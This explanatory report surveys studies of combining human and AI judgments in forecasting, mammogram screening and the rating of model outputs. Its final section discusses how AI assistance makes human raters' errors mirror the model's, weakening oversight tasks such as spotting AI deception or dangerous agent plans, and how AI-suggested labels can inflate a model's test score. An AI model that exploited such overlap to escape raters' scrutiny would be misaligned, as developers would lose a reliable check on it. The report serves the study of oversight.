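Better AI makes shared advice less harmful to a group. In the bone-age example, where people gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.4, halving the AI's standard deviation raised the break-even group size from 4 to 16. In general, for people whose errors are independent of one another's and of the AI's, the break-even size is

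(2/w − 1) × (a person's error variance / the AI's error variance)

where w is the weight on advice. But people should give a better AI more weight. The best weight for an individual using the more accurate AI is 0.8, and at that weight the break-even size is only 6. If everyone copies the AI, it is 4. People who sensibly rely more on a better AI therefore give back most of what the group would have gained from it.

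Human forecasters' errors are not fully independent, which makes the advice more useful. Suppose any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.1, the bottom of the range Spiro cites, and each forecaster's errors have the same correlation with the AI's. The better AI then helps groups of any size at a weight of 0.4, but only groups of up to 10 at a weight of 0.8. Many crowds are larger, including those in Spiro's set, where every question had at least 20 forecasters.

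### When the AI starts from the crowd's forecast

AI forecasts can also depend on human ones. When ForecastBench uses a question from a prediction platform, it includes the platform's forecast from ten days before the deadline. This forecast is often the price in a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price of a bet can be read as a probability. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how well a forecaster would score by copying that forecast. The scores below are on an index where higher is better and always answering 50% earns 50.

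| Forecaster | Score on platform questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's basic AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The basic models did little better than always answering 50% when they weren't given the price. Giving them the price improved their forecasts greatly, but they would have done better still by repeating it. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price. After correcting for the number of tests, none demonstrably beat it, although Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came close.

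The superforecasters saw the price too, so it gave the AI systems no advantage over them. But everyone's score on these questions partly reflects what the crowd already knew. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. This doesn't prove that the model copied the prices, because about half of the platform questions had prices within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100%, where most sensible forecasts would be close to the price anyway. The basic models' gain of more than 16 points is better evidence, because the same models answered the same questions with and without the price.

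A developer has good reason to show an AI the crowd's forecast. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which seeing the median human forecast made AI models 17% to 28% more accurate. But a forecaster who then asks the AI for a second opinion may count the crowd twice. Suppose the forecaster's estimate is 50%, the crowd's is 70%, and the AI's is also 70% because it copied the crowd. Averaging all three gives 63%, but there are only two separate opinions, and averaging those gives 60%. If the forecaster submits 63% to the same platform, the crowd's earlier forecast helps to support its next one.

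An AI that searches the web may find the crowd's forecast and repeat it, much as a chatbot may repeat a doctor's diagnosis. The forecasting problem is harder to fix because a hospital can keep the doctor's answer out of the AI's input. According to Good Judgment, the *Financial Times* tested an AI system on US interest-rate decisions and found that it matched the market but didn't beat it. In its explanation for one meeting, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

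A forecasting company could run its AI with and without access to crowd forecasts and publish both results. The forecast made with access would probably be more accurate, but the one made without it would be a better second opinion for someone who has already seen the crowd's forecast. If only the forecast made with access is available, a forecaster can still compare it with the current market price and examine the AI's reasons for any difference.

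## Is it better to keep human and AI judgments apart and combine them afterwards?

In most of the workflows so far, one person has to weigh the AI's answer against their own, and people often do this badly. An institution can avoid the problem by collecting the two answers separately and combining them with a fixed rule. For numerical estimates, such as forecasts, the rule can be an average. When the person and the AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, their answers can't be averaged, so somebody has to break the tie.

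### The hybrid confirmation tree

A hybrid confirmation tree gives that job to a second person.

1. A person and an AI judge the case separately, and neither sees the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and that person's answer is final.

Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement amounts to the same procedure, provided the AI hasn't seen the doctor's diagnosis.

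Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared the tree with ordinary AI advice on ten existing datasets of over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. They simulated the tree from the answers of people who had worked without AI. For each case, they took every pair of people, compared the first person's answer with the AI's, and used the second person's answer whenever the two differed. They then compared the results with the final answers of people who had seen the AI's advice.

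| Task | AI's accuracy | Tree's lead over advice, in points (95% range) | Cases needing a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 87% | 6.7 (3.0 to 10.3) | 49% |
| Predicting rearrest | 67% | 5.8 (4.6 to 7.1) | 38% |
| Skin cancer, 20 dermatologists | 83% | 4.7 (−3.3 to 12.1) | 35% |
| Spotting deepfake videos | 78% | 4.6 (1.1 to 7.8) | 42% |
| Skin cancer, 109 clinicians | 80% | 3.3 (1.0 to 5.7) | 33% |
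| Spotting false headlines | 52% | 3.0 (−4.2 to 9.9) | 48% |
| Colonoscopy, experts | 79% | 2.2 (0.9 to 3.5) | 20% |
| Mood of book reviews | 84% | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) | 22% |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 79% | 1.1 (−0.1 to 2.5) | 25% |
| Mood of beer reviews | 84% | 0.3 (−1.7 to 2.3) | 30% |

The tree was ahead on all ten, although four of the leads could be due to chance. Pooling the datasets gives a lead of 4.45 points. Nearly two thirds of the cases come from the rearrest task, where the lead was large, and a plain average of the ten leads is 3.4 points. The tree needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases. (The paper also gives the lower figure as 22%, but its own table has 20% for the expert endoscopists.)

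### Why the second person helps

The first person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. The next table shows how often each procedure then reached the right answer.

| | AI right (21% of all cases) | AI wrong (13% of all cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Person who sees the AI's advice | 34% | 80% |
| Separate second person | 71% | 47% |

People who saw the AI's advice mostly kept their first judgment, which helped only when the AI was wrong. When the AI was right, the second person, who had no first judgment to defend, sided with it about twice as often as they did.

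Out of 100 cases, the tree therefore gets about 8 more right than advice does among those where the AI is right, and about 4 fewer among those where the AI is wrong. The net gain of 3.5 cases is close to the plain average of the ten leads. At these rates, the tree does better than advice whenever the AI is right in more than 47% of disagreements. In these datasets, the AI was right in about 62% of them.

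However, the tree is poor at catching an AI's mistakes. On the cases the AI got wrong, the tree was 12 points less accurate than people with advice and 17 points less accurate than people without it. The AI's answer couldn't have swayed either person in the tree, because neither had seen it, but the tree still counts that answer as a vote. When the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the tree reached the right answer only if the second person agreed with the first, which happened less than half the time.

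The rates for people with advice are close to those of the doctors Cabitza and colleagues studied, but they are rough estimates. In four of the ten datasets, people with advice gave no first judgment, so Berger and colleagues had to compare them with people who had no advice to infer how many had changed their minds.

### A worked case

Suppose people are right on 70% of yes-or-no cases, an AI is right on 80%, and all their errors are independent. If h is a person's accuracy and a is the AI's, the tree's accuracy is

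ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah

The first term covers the cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers those where only the first person is right and the second person agrees, and the third those where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. With advice, the same person settles the disagreement, so the accuracy is

ha + h(1 − a)(1 − f) + (1 − h)at

where t is the share of correct contradicting advice the person follows and f is the share of wrong contradicting advice. The average rates in the ten datasets were 0.34 and 0.20.

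| Who is right at first | Share of cases | Right with the tree | Right with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Only the person | 0.14 | 0.14 × 0.70 = 0.098 | 0.14 × 0.80 = 0.112 |
| Only the AI | 0.24 | 0.24 × 0.70 = 0.168 | 0.24 × 0.34 = 0.082 |
| Neither | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 0.826 | 0.754 |

The tree is right on 82.6% of cases, compared with 75.4% for advice, 80% for the AI alone and 78.4% for a majority vote of three people. The tree uses 1.38 people per case on average, while the vote uses 2.42 even if the third person votes only to break ties.

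Real second people did worse than this when the AI was wrong. Their accuracy was 71% when the AI was right and 47% when it was wrong, but the two figures would have been about equal if they had erred independently of the AI. Cases that mislead an AI apparently tend to mislead people too. Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI model shows success in breast cancer screening*, reports a similar finding from a Dutch study, in which radiologists made more mistakes on the mammograms that an AI was uncertain about. With the observed rates, the tree's accuracy in the worked case falls to 79.6%, which is still 4 points better than advice but no better than the AI alone.

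The two people's errors can also be correlated. A companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), accounts for this with a formula that treats the AI and the second person as if each sometimes copied the first person's answer and otherwise judged independently. The table applies this formula to the worked case, assuming that the first person's errors are equally correlated with the AI's and the second person's.

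| Error correlation | Tree | Advice | Cases needing a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.6% | 75.4% | 38% |
| 0.3 | 77.3% | 74.6% | 27% |
| 0.6 | 73.3% | 73.8% | 16% |

As the errors become more alike, the tree sends fewer cases to the second person, and that person is more likely to repeat the first one's mistake. At a correlation of 0.6, advice does slightly better than the tree. The tree also cannot correct an error that the first person and the AI share. These shared errors make up about a third of the tree's mistakes when errors are independent and about half when the correlation is 0.3.

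### Poor discrimination or too much caution?

Taking advice well requires discrimination, and it also requires a sensible general willingness to accept advice. Berger and colleagues separate the two with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. In their version, every piece of contradicting advice seems more or less convincing, and a person accepts it if it passes some threshold. Correct advice seems more convincing on average, and the size of that difference, in standard deviations, is the person's discrimination, d′. The response bias, c, shows where the threshold lies. A positive c means the person tends to reject advice and a negative c means they tend to accept it. The formulas are

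d′ = z(t) − z(f)

c = −½ [z(t) + z(f)]

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

People who saw advice accepted it 34% of the time when it was correct (t) and 20% of the time when it was wrong (f). They were therefore poor at telling correct advice from wrong (d′ = 0.43) and reluctant to accept either (c = 0.63). Berger and colleagues conclude that the tree does better for both reasons, but mainly emphasise the poor discrimination.

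The same formulas can describe the second person in the tree, who sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong.

| | Sides with a correct AI | Sides with a wrong AI | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person who sees the advice | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Separate second person | 71% | 53% | 0.48 | −0.31 |

By this measure, the second person was barely better at telling when the AI was right, and differed mainly in siding with it much more often. The comparison is approximate because it uses averages over very different tasks, but it suggests that most of the tree's lead comes from overcoming people's reluctance to change their minds.

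If so, people who saw the advice could have gained a lot by accepting more of it. In the worked case, someone with a d′ of 0.43 does best by following 93% of the correct advice and 85% of the wrong advice, which raises their accuracy from 75.4% to 80.4%. But this person is almost copying the AI, which is right 80% of the time on its own. To match the tree's 82.6%, they would need to roughly double their d′, to about 0.9.

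The best remedy differs between tasks. People could barely tell fake hotel reviews from real ones (51% accuracy), while the AI was right 87% of the time, so they would have matched the tree by accepting more of its advice. On the book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. Their response bias was already close to neutral, so they could have matched the tree only with much better discrimination.

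The model correctly identified the better procedure in 37 of 41 comparisons, but its inputs came from the same data as the results. The comparisons therefore show that the two quantities are enough to account for the differences, but not that they would predict the result in a new hospital or for a new task.

### What the simulations leave out

These simulations broke ties using judgments that the second reviewers had already made in the ordinary way, without knowing of any disagreement. A reviewer who knows that a colleague and an AI disagree may look more carefully, or may favour the colleague. If the reviewer can also see both answers, their judgment is no longer independent of either.

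The tree also uses more human labour than the procedure it beats. Berger and colleagues compare it with one person who sees advice, and don't test letting that person also call on a colleague. Suppose that, in the worked case, the first person answers, sees the AI's advice and may revise, and a second person decides only if the first still disagrees with the AI. If the second person errs independently, this procedure is right on 83.1% of cases and needs a second person in 27%, while the tree is right on 82.6% and needs one in 38%. So in this example, the improvement comes from adding the second person, and hiding the AI's answer from the first contributes nothing.

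The tree works better when the second person is more accurate. Berger and colleagues sorted people into thirds by their unaided accuracy in the five datasets where the same people worked with and without AI. Compared with taking advice, the tree raised accuracy by 8 points when the first person was from the bottom third and by 1.9 points when they were from the top third. With a second person from the bottom third, the tree was 1 to 3 points less accurate than advice, but with one from the top third it was 6 to 17 points more accurate. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors read every case and reserve its best diagnosticians for disagreements. Replacing the second person with another AI would be cheaper, but models from different companies tend to make the same errors.

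Explaining the AI's advice is another way to improve on ordinary advice. Four of the datasets included people who had seen explanations, in 16 variations, and Berger and colleagues report that the tree was more accurate in 11. But in three of those 11, people had seen highlighted words or example reviews without the AI's answer. In seven of the other eight, the range of plausible differences included zero. The exception was the larger skin cancer dataset, where the tree led by about 3 points. The tree did worse than advice in three variations, all with the hotel reviews. It trailed by 6 points when people saw the AI's answer and a statement of how accurate the AI was.

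In the companion paper, Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six datasets. One used the same deepfake videos as before, and the others covered skin cancer, rearrest and geopolitical forecasting. The tree beat a majority vote of three people by 2 to 10 points and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions, but it was less accurate than the AI alone on all six datasets. The researchers defend the tree partly on the grounds that at least one person has approved every final decision. That matters where people have to answer for the result, or where the AI might fail in ways that a test set doesn't reveal.

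Keeping the judgments apart also rules out joint reasoning. The second person has to choose one of two answers, whereas the physicians in the sepsis experiment seemed to benefit from moving partway toward a poor recommendation. A doctor and an AI that never exchange reasons can't discover that one of them has overlooked a test result. All the datasets reduced the question to two options, so they can't show how much accuracy is lost without joint reasoning.

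### Two readings of every mammogram

Many breast screening programmes already collect separate judgments from two people, who each read the mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. According to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), the second reader may or may not see the first one's decision. An arbitration panel settles disagreements and in some programmes also reviews every suspected cancer. If an AI replaces the second reader and the first reader can't see its output, the procedure is close to a hybrid confirmation tree.

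Van Winkel, Peters and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an independent second reader*, simulated the first half of this procedure with 42,236 Dutch mammograms. Of these, 580 were from women known to have developed breast cancer within four years.

| | Two human readers | One human reader and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms recalled | 1,244 (2.9%) | 2,112 (5.0%) |
| Cancers found at the original screening | 291 | 282 |
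| Cancers diagnosed only later | – | 67 |

Replacing one reader with the AI would have missed nine of the cancers found at screening but flagged 67 that were found later. It would also have recalled 868 more women, or about 15 for each additional cancer. Van Winkel and colleagues conclude that the AI needs an effective arbitration process. The benefit depends on whether arbitrators can dismiss the false alarms without dismissing the extra cancers.

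### What happens when people arbitrate

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this with real arbitrators. They used the mammograms of 45,602 women from two London screening centres and an AI made by Google, where several of the authors work. One arm kept the two original readers' decisions, and the other replaced the second reader's decision with the AI's. Pairs drawn from 22 experienced readers then arbitrated 8,732 cases, as they would in a clinic.

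With the AI as second reader, final decisions caught 49.2% of cancers, compared with 48.0% for two human readers, and correctly cleared 96.8% of healthy women, compared with 96.5%. The study counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months later, so no reader could have caught them all. The AI was therefore about as good a second reader as a person, and it halved the ordinary readings people had to do. But arbitrations rose from 3.9% to 9.4% of cases at one centre and from 11.3% to 13.8% at the other. Assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, Warren and colleagues estimate that the centres would save 36% and 44% of their reading time, although the counts they report suggest a saving of about a third at both.

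But most of the extra cancers flagged were dismissed in arbitration. The next table shows how many of the cancers missed by the original screening were flagged before and after arbitration.

| | Two human readers | One human reader and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, before arbitration | 15.4% | 32.4% |
| The same cancers, after arbitration | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening, before arbitration | 12.8% | 34.0% |
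| The same cancers, after arbitration | 5.5% | 8.1% |

The AI had flagged roughly 105 of the cancers that the original screening had missed, and the arbitrators overruled it on 80 of them, or about three quarters. They also overruled it on 74% of the healthy women it had flagged (2,307 of 3,124). The arbitrators therefore showed almost no ability to tell the AI's correct flags on these missed cancers from its false alarms.

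The arbitrators often had good reason to reject a correct flag. In 36 of the 84 overruled cancers whose location was recorded, the AI had marked only the wrong places. Many of the women also had earlier mammograms, which the AI didn't use, and the arbitrators may have seen no change since then. Because the original readers had missed these cancers, a new reader who hadn't seen the AI's opinion would probably have missed many of them too. If a person must confirm every recall, an AI can add little when it detects something that people can't see.

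The arbitrators could see which opinion came from the AI, and they didn't trust it much. In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 said they "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest of five options. A Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, suggests that such distrust can go too far. Its radiologists read the mammograms without seeing the AI's results, and a consensus conference also discussed cases that only the AI had flagged, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026). Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports what the conference decided.

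| Who flagged the mammogram | Recalled after discussion | Recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| The AI | 4.6% | 22% |
| Two radiologists | 57.2% | |
| One radiologist and the AI | 38.6% | 25% |

The conference recalled women a third as often when only the AI had flagged them as when only a human had, but these recalls were more than six times as likely to find cancer. A stricter standard for the AI would produce some of that difference, because only its most convincing flags would lead to recalls. But 1.0% of all the mammograms flagged only by the AI led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 0.5% of those flagged only by a human. The conference could probably have found more cancers by applying the same standard to both.

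### Showing radiologists the AI's output

A larger Swedish trial, MASAI, instead showed radiologists what the AI had found. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, 2026). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results for about 106,000 women, half of whom had standard double reading without AI.

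Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were slightly rarer with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women versus 1.76), but the difference could be due to chance. The AI also cut the number of readings by 44%, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026).

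MASAI found 29% more cancers at screening than standard double reading, while replacing one radiologist with a separate AI reader in ScreenTrustCAD found only 4% more. The two trials used the AI in different ways, and the review advises against pooling their results, so this difference doesn't show that radiologists should see the AI's output. In MASAI, the AI both decided how many people would read each mammogram and showed them where to look, and either could explain the extra cancers found. A fair test would use the same AI and the same number of readers, and randomly show or hide the AI's marks.

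A programme can also show the AI's opinion only after the radiologist has formed their own. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a "safety net" used in Germany, which alerted radiologists when they had judged a mammogram normal but the AI found it highly suspicious. Among 260,739 examinations with AI, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, or 48%. The accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about one for every 11 alerts shown. So radiologists sometimes change their judgment, at least when alerts are rare and often right, and this takes less labour than a second reading of every case. The figures don't show how many cancers were among the rejected alerts.

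### Does it matter whose marks they are?

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, examined how a second reader responds to a first reader's marks on a mammogram. Four French radiologists each read the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The AI had already marked a random half of the images, and one of five other radiologists had marked each of the rest. In half of the cases, the second readers were told who had made the marks. They could accept marks, dismiss them or add their own.

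| First reader | Cancers found by first reader | Cancers found after second reading | Accuracy of first reader | Accuracy after second reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 83.6% | 85.2% | 74.0% | 80.8% |
| Radiologist | 84.3% | 90.7% | 84.5% | 85.0% |

The second readers improved the AI's accuracy much more than their colleagues', mostly by dismissing its false alarms. After allowing for whether the first reader was right, Sossavi and colleagues found that the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the marks came from the AI. They think this suggests that radiologists scrutinise an AI more closely than a colleague. Another explanation is that the AI's mistakes were easier to spot. Some of its marks were on ordinary tissue, and the second readers corrected 63% of its false alarms about large benign calcium deposits but only 21% of those about benign lumps.

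The distrust also led second readers to miss cancers. The AI and the radiologists had found nearly the same share of cancers on the first reading, but the second reading raised that share by 6 percentage points when a radiologist had read first and by less than 2 when the AI had. Second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, but none that a radiologist had. If they had kept those 13, they would have found about 92% of the cancers in the AI's half.

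Knowing whether a human or the AI had made the marks seems to have helped. Second readers corrected a first reader's error in 19.1% of readings when they knew and 13.6% when they didn't. These figures combine human and AI first readers, so they don't support the abstract's implication that people corrected the AI more often when they knew it was the AI. Six of the 13 dismissals happened when the second reader hadn't been told the source, so bias from knowing the marks were the AI's can't explain them all. A reader who has just dismissed several false alarms may become quicker to dismiss the next mark.

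Every second reader saw the first reader's marks, so the study can't show whether they would have done better reading the images before seeing the marks. Second readers missed 32 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed. An unmarked image may have reassured them, or the cancers may have been hard for anyone to see. A screening centre could find out by hiding the marks from a random half of its second readers until they had recorded a decision.

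## What happens to human ratings of AI output when the raters use AI help?

A breast screening programme eventually finds out which of its readers were right, because the cancers they missed show up later. AI developers often have no such check. They pay people to rate their models' answers and treat those ratings as the truth, so if an AI system influences the ratings, the developers may have nothing to compare them with.

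### Why developers need human ratings

Developers use human ratings to train and test models. In a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model writes several answers to the same question and people rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. The developer then trains the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. For testing, people label a set of examples, and the developer counts how often the model's answers match the labels.

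Rating gets harder as answers get longer and more specialised. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's contractors reviewed code that ChatGPT had written. Half had at least five years' experience with Python, and they typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code, but they caught far fewer bugs than AI models did.

A rater in that position has good reason to ask an AI for help. But suppose a chatbot gives the wrong deadline for filing a legal claim, and the rater checks the answer with an assistant built on the same model. The assistant has probably learned the same wrong deadline, so it approves the answer, and the developer's records show that a person checked it. If every rater takes the same mistake from the assistant, it doesn't average out, just as the AI's error didn't in the bone-age example. The reward model then learns to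 treat the mistake as something people prefer.

### Critics that look for bugs

McAleese and colleagues trained one of the first such assistants, CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques of code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one, so that they knew where the bugs were. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than human reviewers did. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. However, it also reported more nonexistent bugs than human reviewers did. Contractors who edited its drafts wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT alone.

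The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Second raters who saw no critique gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This suggests that the critic found real problems. However, the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had faulted, and some contractors may have believed in bugs that weren't there. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics could introduce new, consistent biases into ratings and so make the trained model worse.

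*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI reviewer now checks every proposed code change at OpenAI. By October 2025 it was also checking more than 100,000 outside changes a day. The reviewer uses the same underlying model as Codex, the company's code-writing system. Programmers changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on code written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% of its comments on code written by people. The researchers conclude that the reviewer remains about as effective on the model's own code. But this comparison counts only the problems the reviewer raised, so it misses any bug that the model both wrote and overlooked. In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer found a smaller share of the bugs in Codex's code than in human code. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, because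 teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

### Showing evidence or showing a verdict

An assistant can also help raters without telling them what to conclude. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people recruited online to judge whether sentences from the chatbot Gemini were factually accurate. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, quoted relevant passages, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed.

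The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, and a majority vote of raters was right on 80.6%. But the raters were more accurate on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. Using their votes on those sentences and the AI's verdicts on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then gave separate groups of about 72 raters different parts of the fact-checker's output. The table shows individual raters' accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences.

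| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | clearly lower than with no help |
| The same, plus the AI's confidence | 84% | clearly lower than with no help |

Only the search results and quotations helped raters when the AI was right without doing detectable harm when it was wrong. Seeing the AI's verdict with its reasoning helped raters more when the AI was right, but hurt them so much when it was wrong that their overall accuracy didn't detectably improve. The quotations may have done no detectable harm partly because they were often sound even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them.

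Combined accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3% when the majority votes came from raters who had seen the quotations. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, unaided raters' accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a detectable difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the full output with the verdict and confidence now lowered accuracy.

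Sending people only the cases where the AI is unsure also leaves its confident mistakes unchecked. The reported figures imply that about 125 of the fact-checker's 236 errors were on sentences no rater would have seen. Those errors make up three quarters of the roughly 167 left in the best combination.

### Raters who repeat the model's mistakes

Offering raters several possible answers doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), raters saw the two answers GPT-5-mini ranked most likely, with a short explanation of each. On the questions where the model was least confident, this raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and 5.3 where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

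*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by some of the same researchers, found that help made raters worse at catching the model's mistakes. The researchers collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items. The tasks resembled AI oversight work, such as spotting deception, checking facts and deciding whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. Some raters worked alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, or worked through each item in smaller steps, most of which Google's Gemini had already filled in. The researchers combined three raters' answers by vote.

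| | Right overall | Right where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% |
| Smaller steps with Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% |

With AI help, the raters' errors became much more like the model's, but their overall accuracy barely changed, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the help was harmless. The reported figures imply that the correlation between the raters' errors and the model's rose from 0.39 to 0.62 with Sonnet's help and from 0.41 to 0.68 with Gemini's. Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.60 between the two models' errors. By this measure, raters with AI help were no more independent of the model than a second model would have been. Raters recognised 89.7% of the detailed dangerous plans unaided, but only 81.2%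 with Sonnet's candidates and 84.9% with Gemini's steps.

Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the change. The assistants also had no web search, while the comparison models had it on two of the eight question sets.

Not all of the overlap came from deference. Raters saw Sonnet's candidate answers in random order, with no sign of which one it preferred. On a test of spotting lies, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time, compared with at least a third if they had picked at random. They were apparently drawn to the wrong answer itself or to the reason given for it.

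Collecting the judgments separately did not solve the problem here either. Someone who always knew whether to trust Sonnet or the unaided raters would have been right on 78.0% of items, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. Shi and colleagues tried many rules for choosing between a model and the raters, mostly based on how confident each was. Across 260 set-ups, even the best rule in each scored on average 0.3 points lower than always using the better of the two sources.

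### When a model helps write its own answer key

Suggested labels cause a further problem when developers use them for testing. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label quotations from community conversations, mostly about COVID-19 vaccination in New York. Five people labelled each New York quotation, choosing from 20 possible labels such as "not wanting to get the virus". Some participants worked alone and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4.

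When annotators worked without seeing GPT-4's labels, their majority choices included 40% of those labels. When annotators saw the labels first, that share rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the labels were displayed. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. The number of quotations labeled "basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19, which could change a health department's view of why people get vaccinated.

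Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and unwarranted labels. GPT-4's own labels were the same in both comparisons, but they scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the ones GPT-4 had influenced. The usual signs of quality would not have revealed the problem, because annotators with suggestions felt more confident, agreed with one another more, and did just as well on easy questions included to check that they understood the task.

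This can distort a comparison between models. Suppose model A labels 80 of 100 yes-or-no items correctly, model B 85, and unaided raters 90, all with independent errors. The raters then see A's labels and adopt them in half of the cases where they would have disagreed.

| | Unaided raters | Raters who saw A's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels that are right | 90 | 85 |
| Model A's score | 74 | 87 |
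| Model B's score | 78 | 74.5 |

A and the unaided raters disagree on 26 items, and the raters are right on 18 of them. If the raters adopt A's label on half of these items, they correct 4 of their mistakes and introduce 9 new ones. The answer key becomes less accurate, but A's score rises by 13 points and passes that of B, the more accurate model. B would score higher if it shared some of A's mistakes, so this kind of test favors models that resemble the one that supplied the suggestions.

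Suggestions need not have this effect. If the raters adopted A's label only when it was right, 98 of the human labels would be right and A would score 82, close to its true 80. Some of GPT-4's higher score may be deserved because its suggestions corrected human mistakes, since a person choosing among 20 labels can easily overlook one that fits. But Schroeder and colleagues had no independent answer key, so they couldn't tell how often the suggestions corrected a mistake.

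An AI can also limit what raters see. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a procedure in which a model first removed search results it classified as irrelevant, and people judged only the rest. Raters in this setup can't correct the model when it removes a relevant result.

### Unaided people are wrong too

Human labels made without AI can also be wrong. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), assessors employed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology judged whether a cited passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence written by an AI. Their labels matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time when they worked alone and 72% when they saw its label first. The two conditions used different topics, so a difference in difficulty may explain part of the increase.

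An independent person then re-judged 537 of the disagreements from scratch. Where the original assessors had worked alone, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessors 31% of the time. Some assessors had missed supporting statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. Another model, Llama 3.1, also agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the assessors, but that is weaker evidence because models tend to make similar mistakes.

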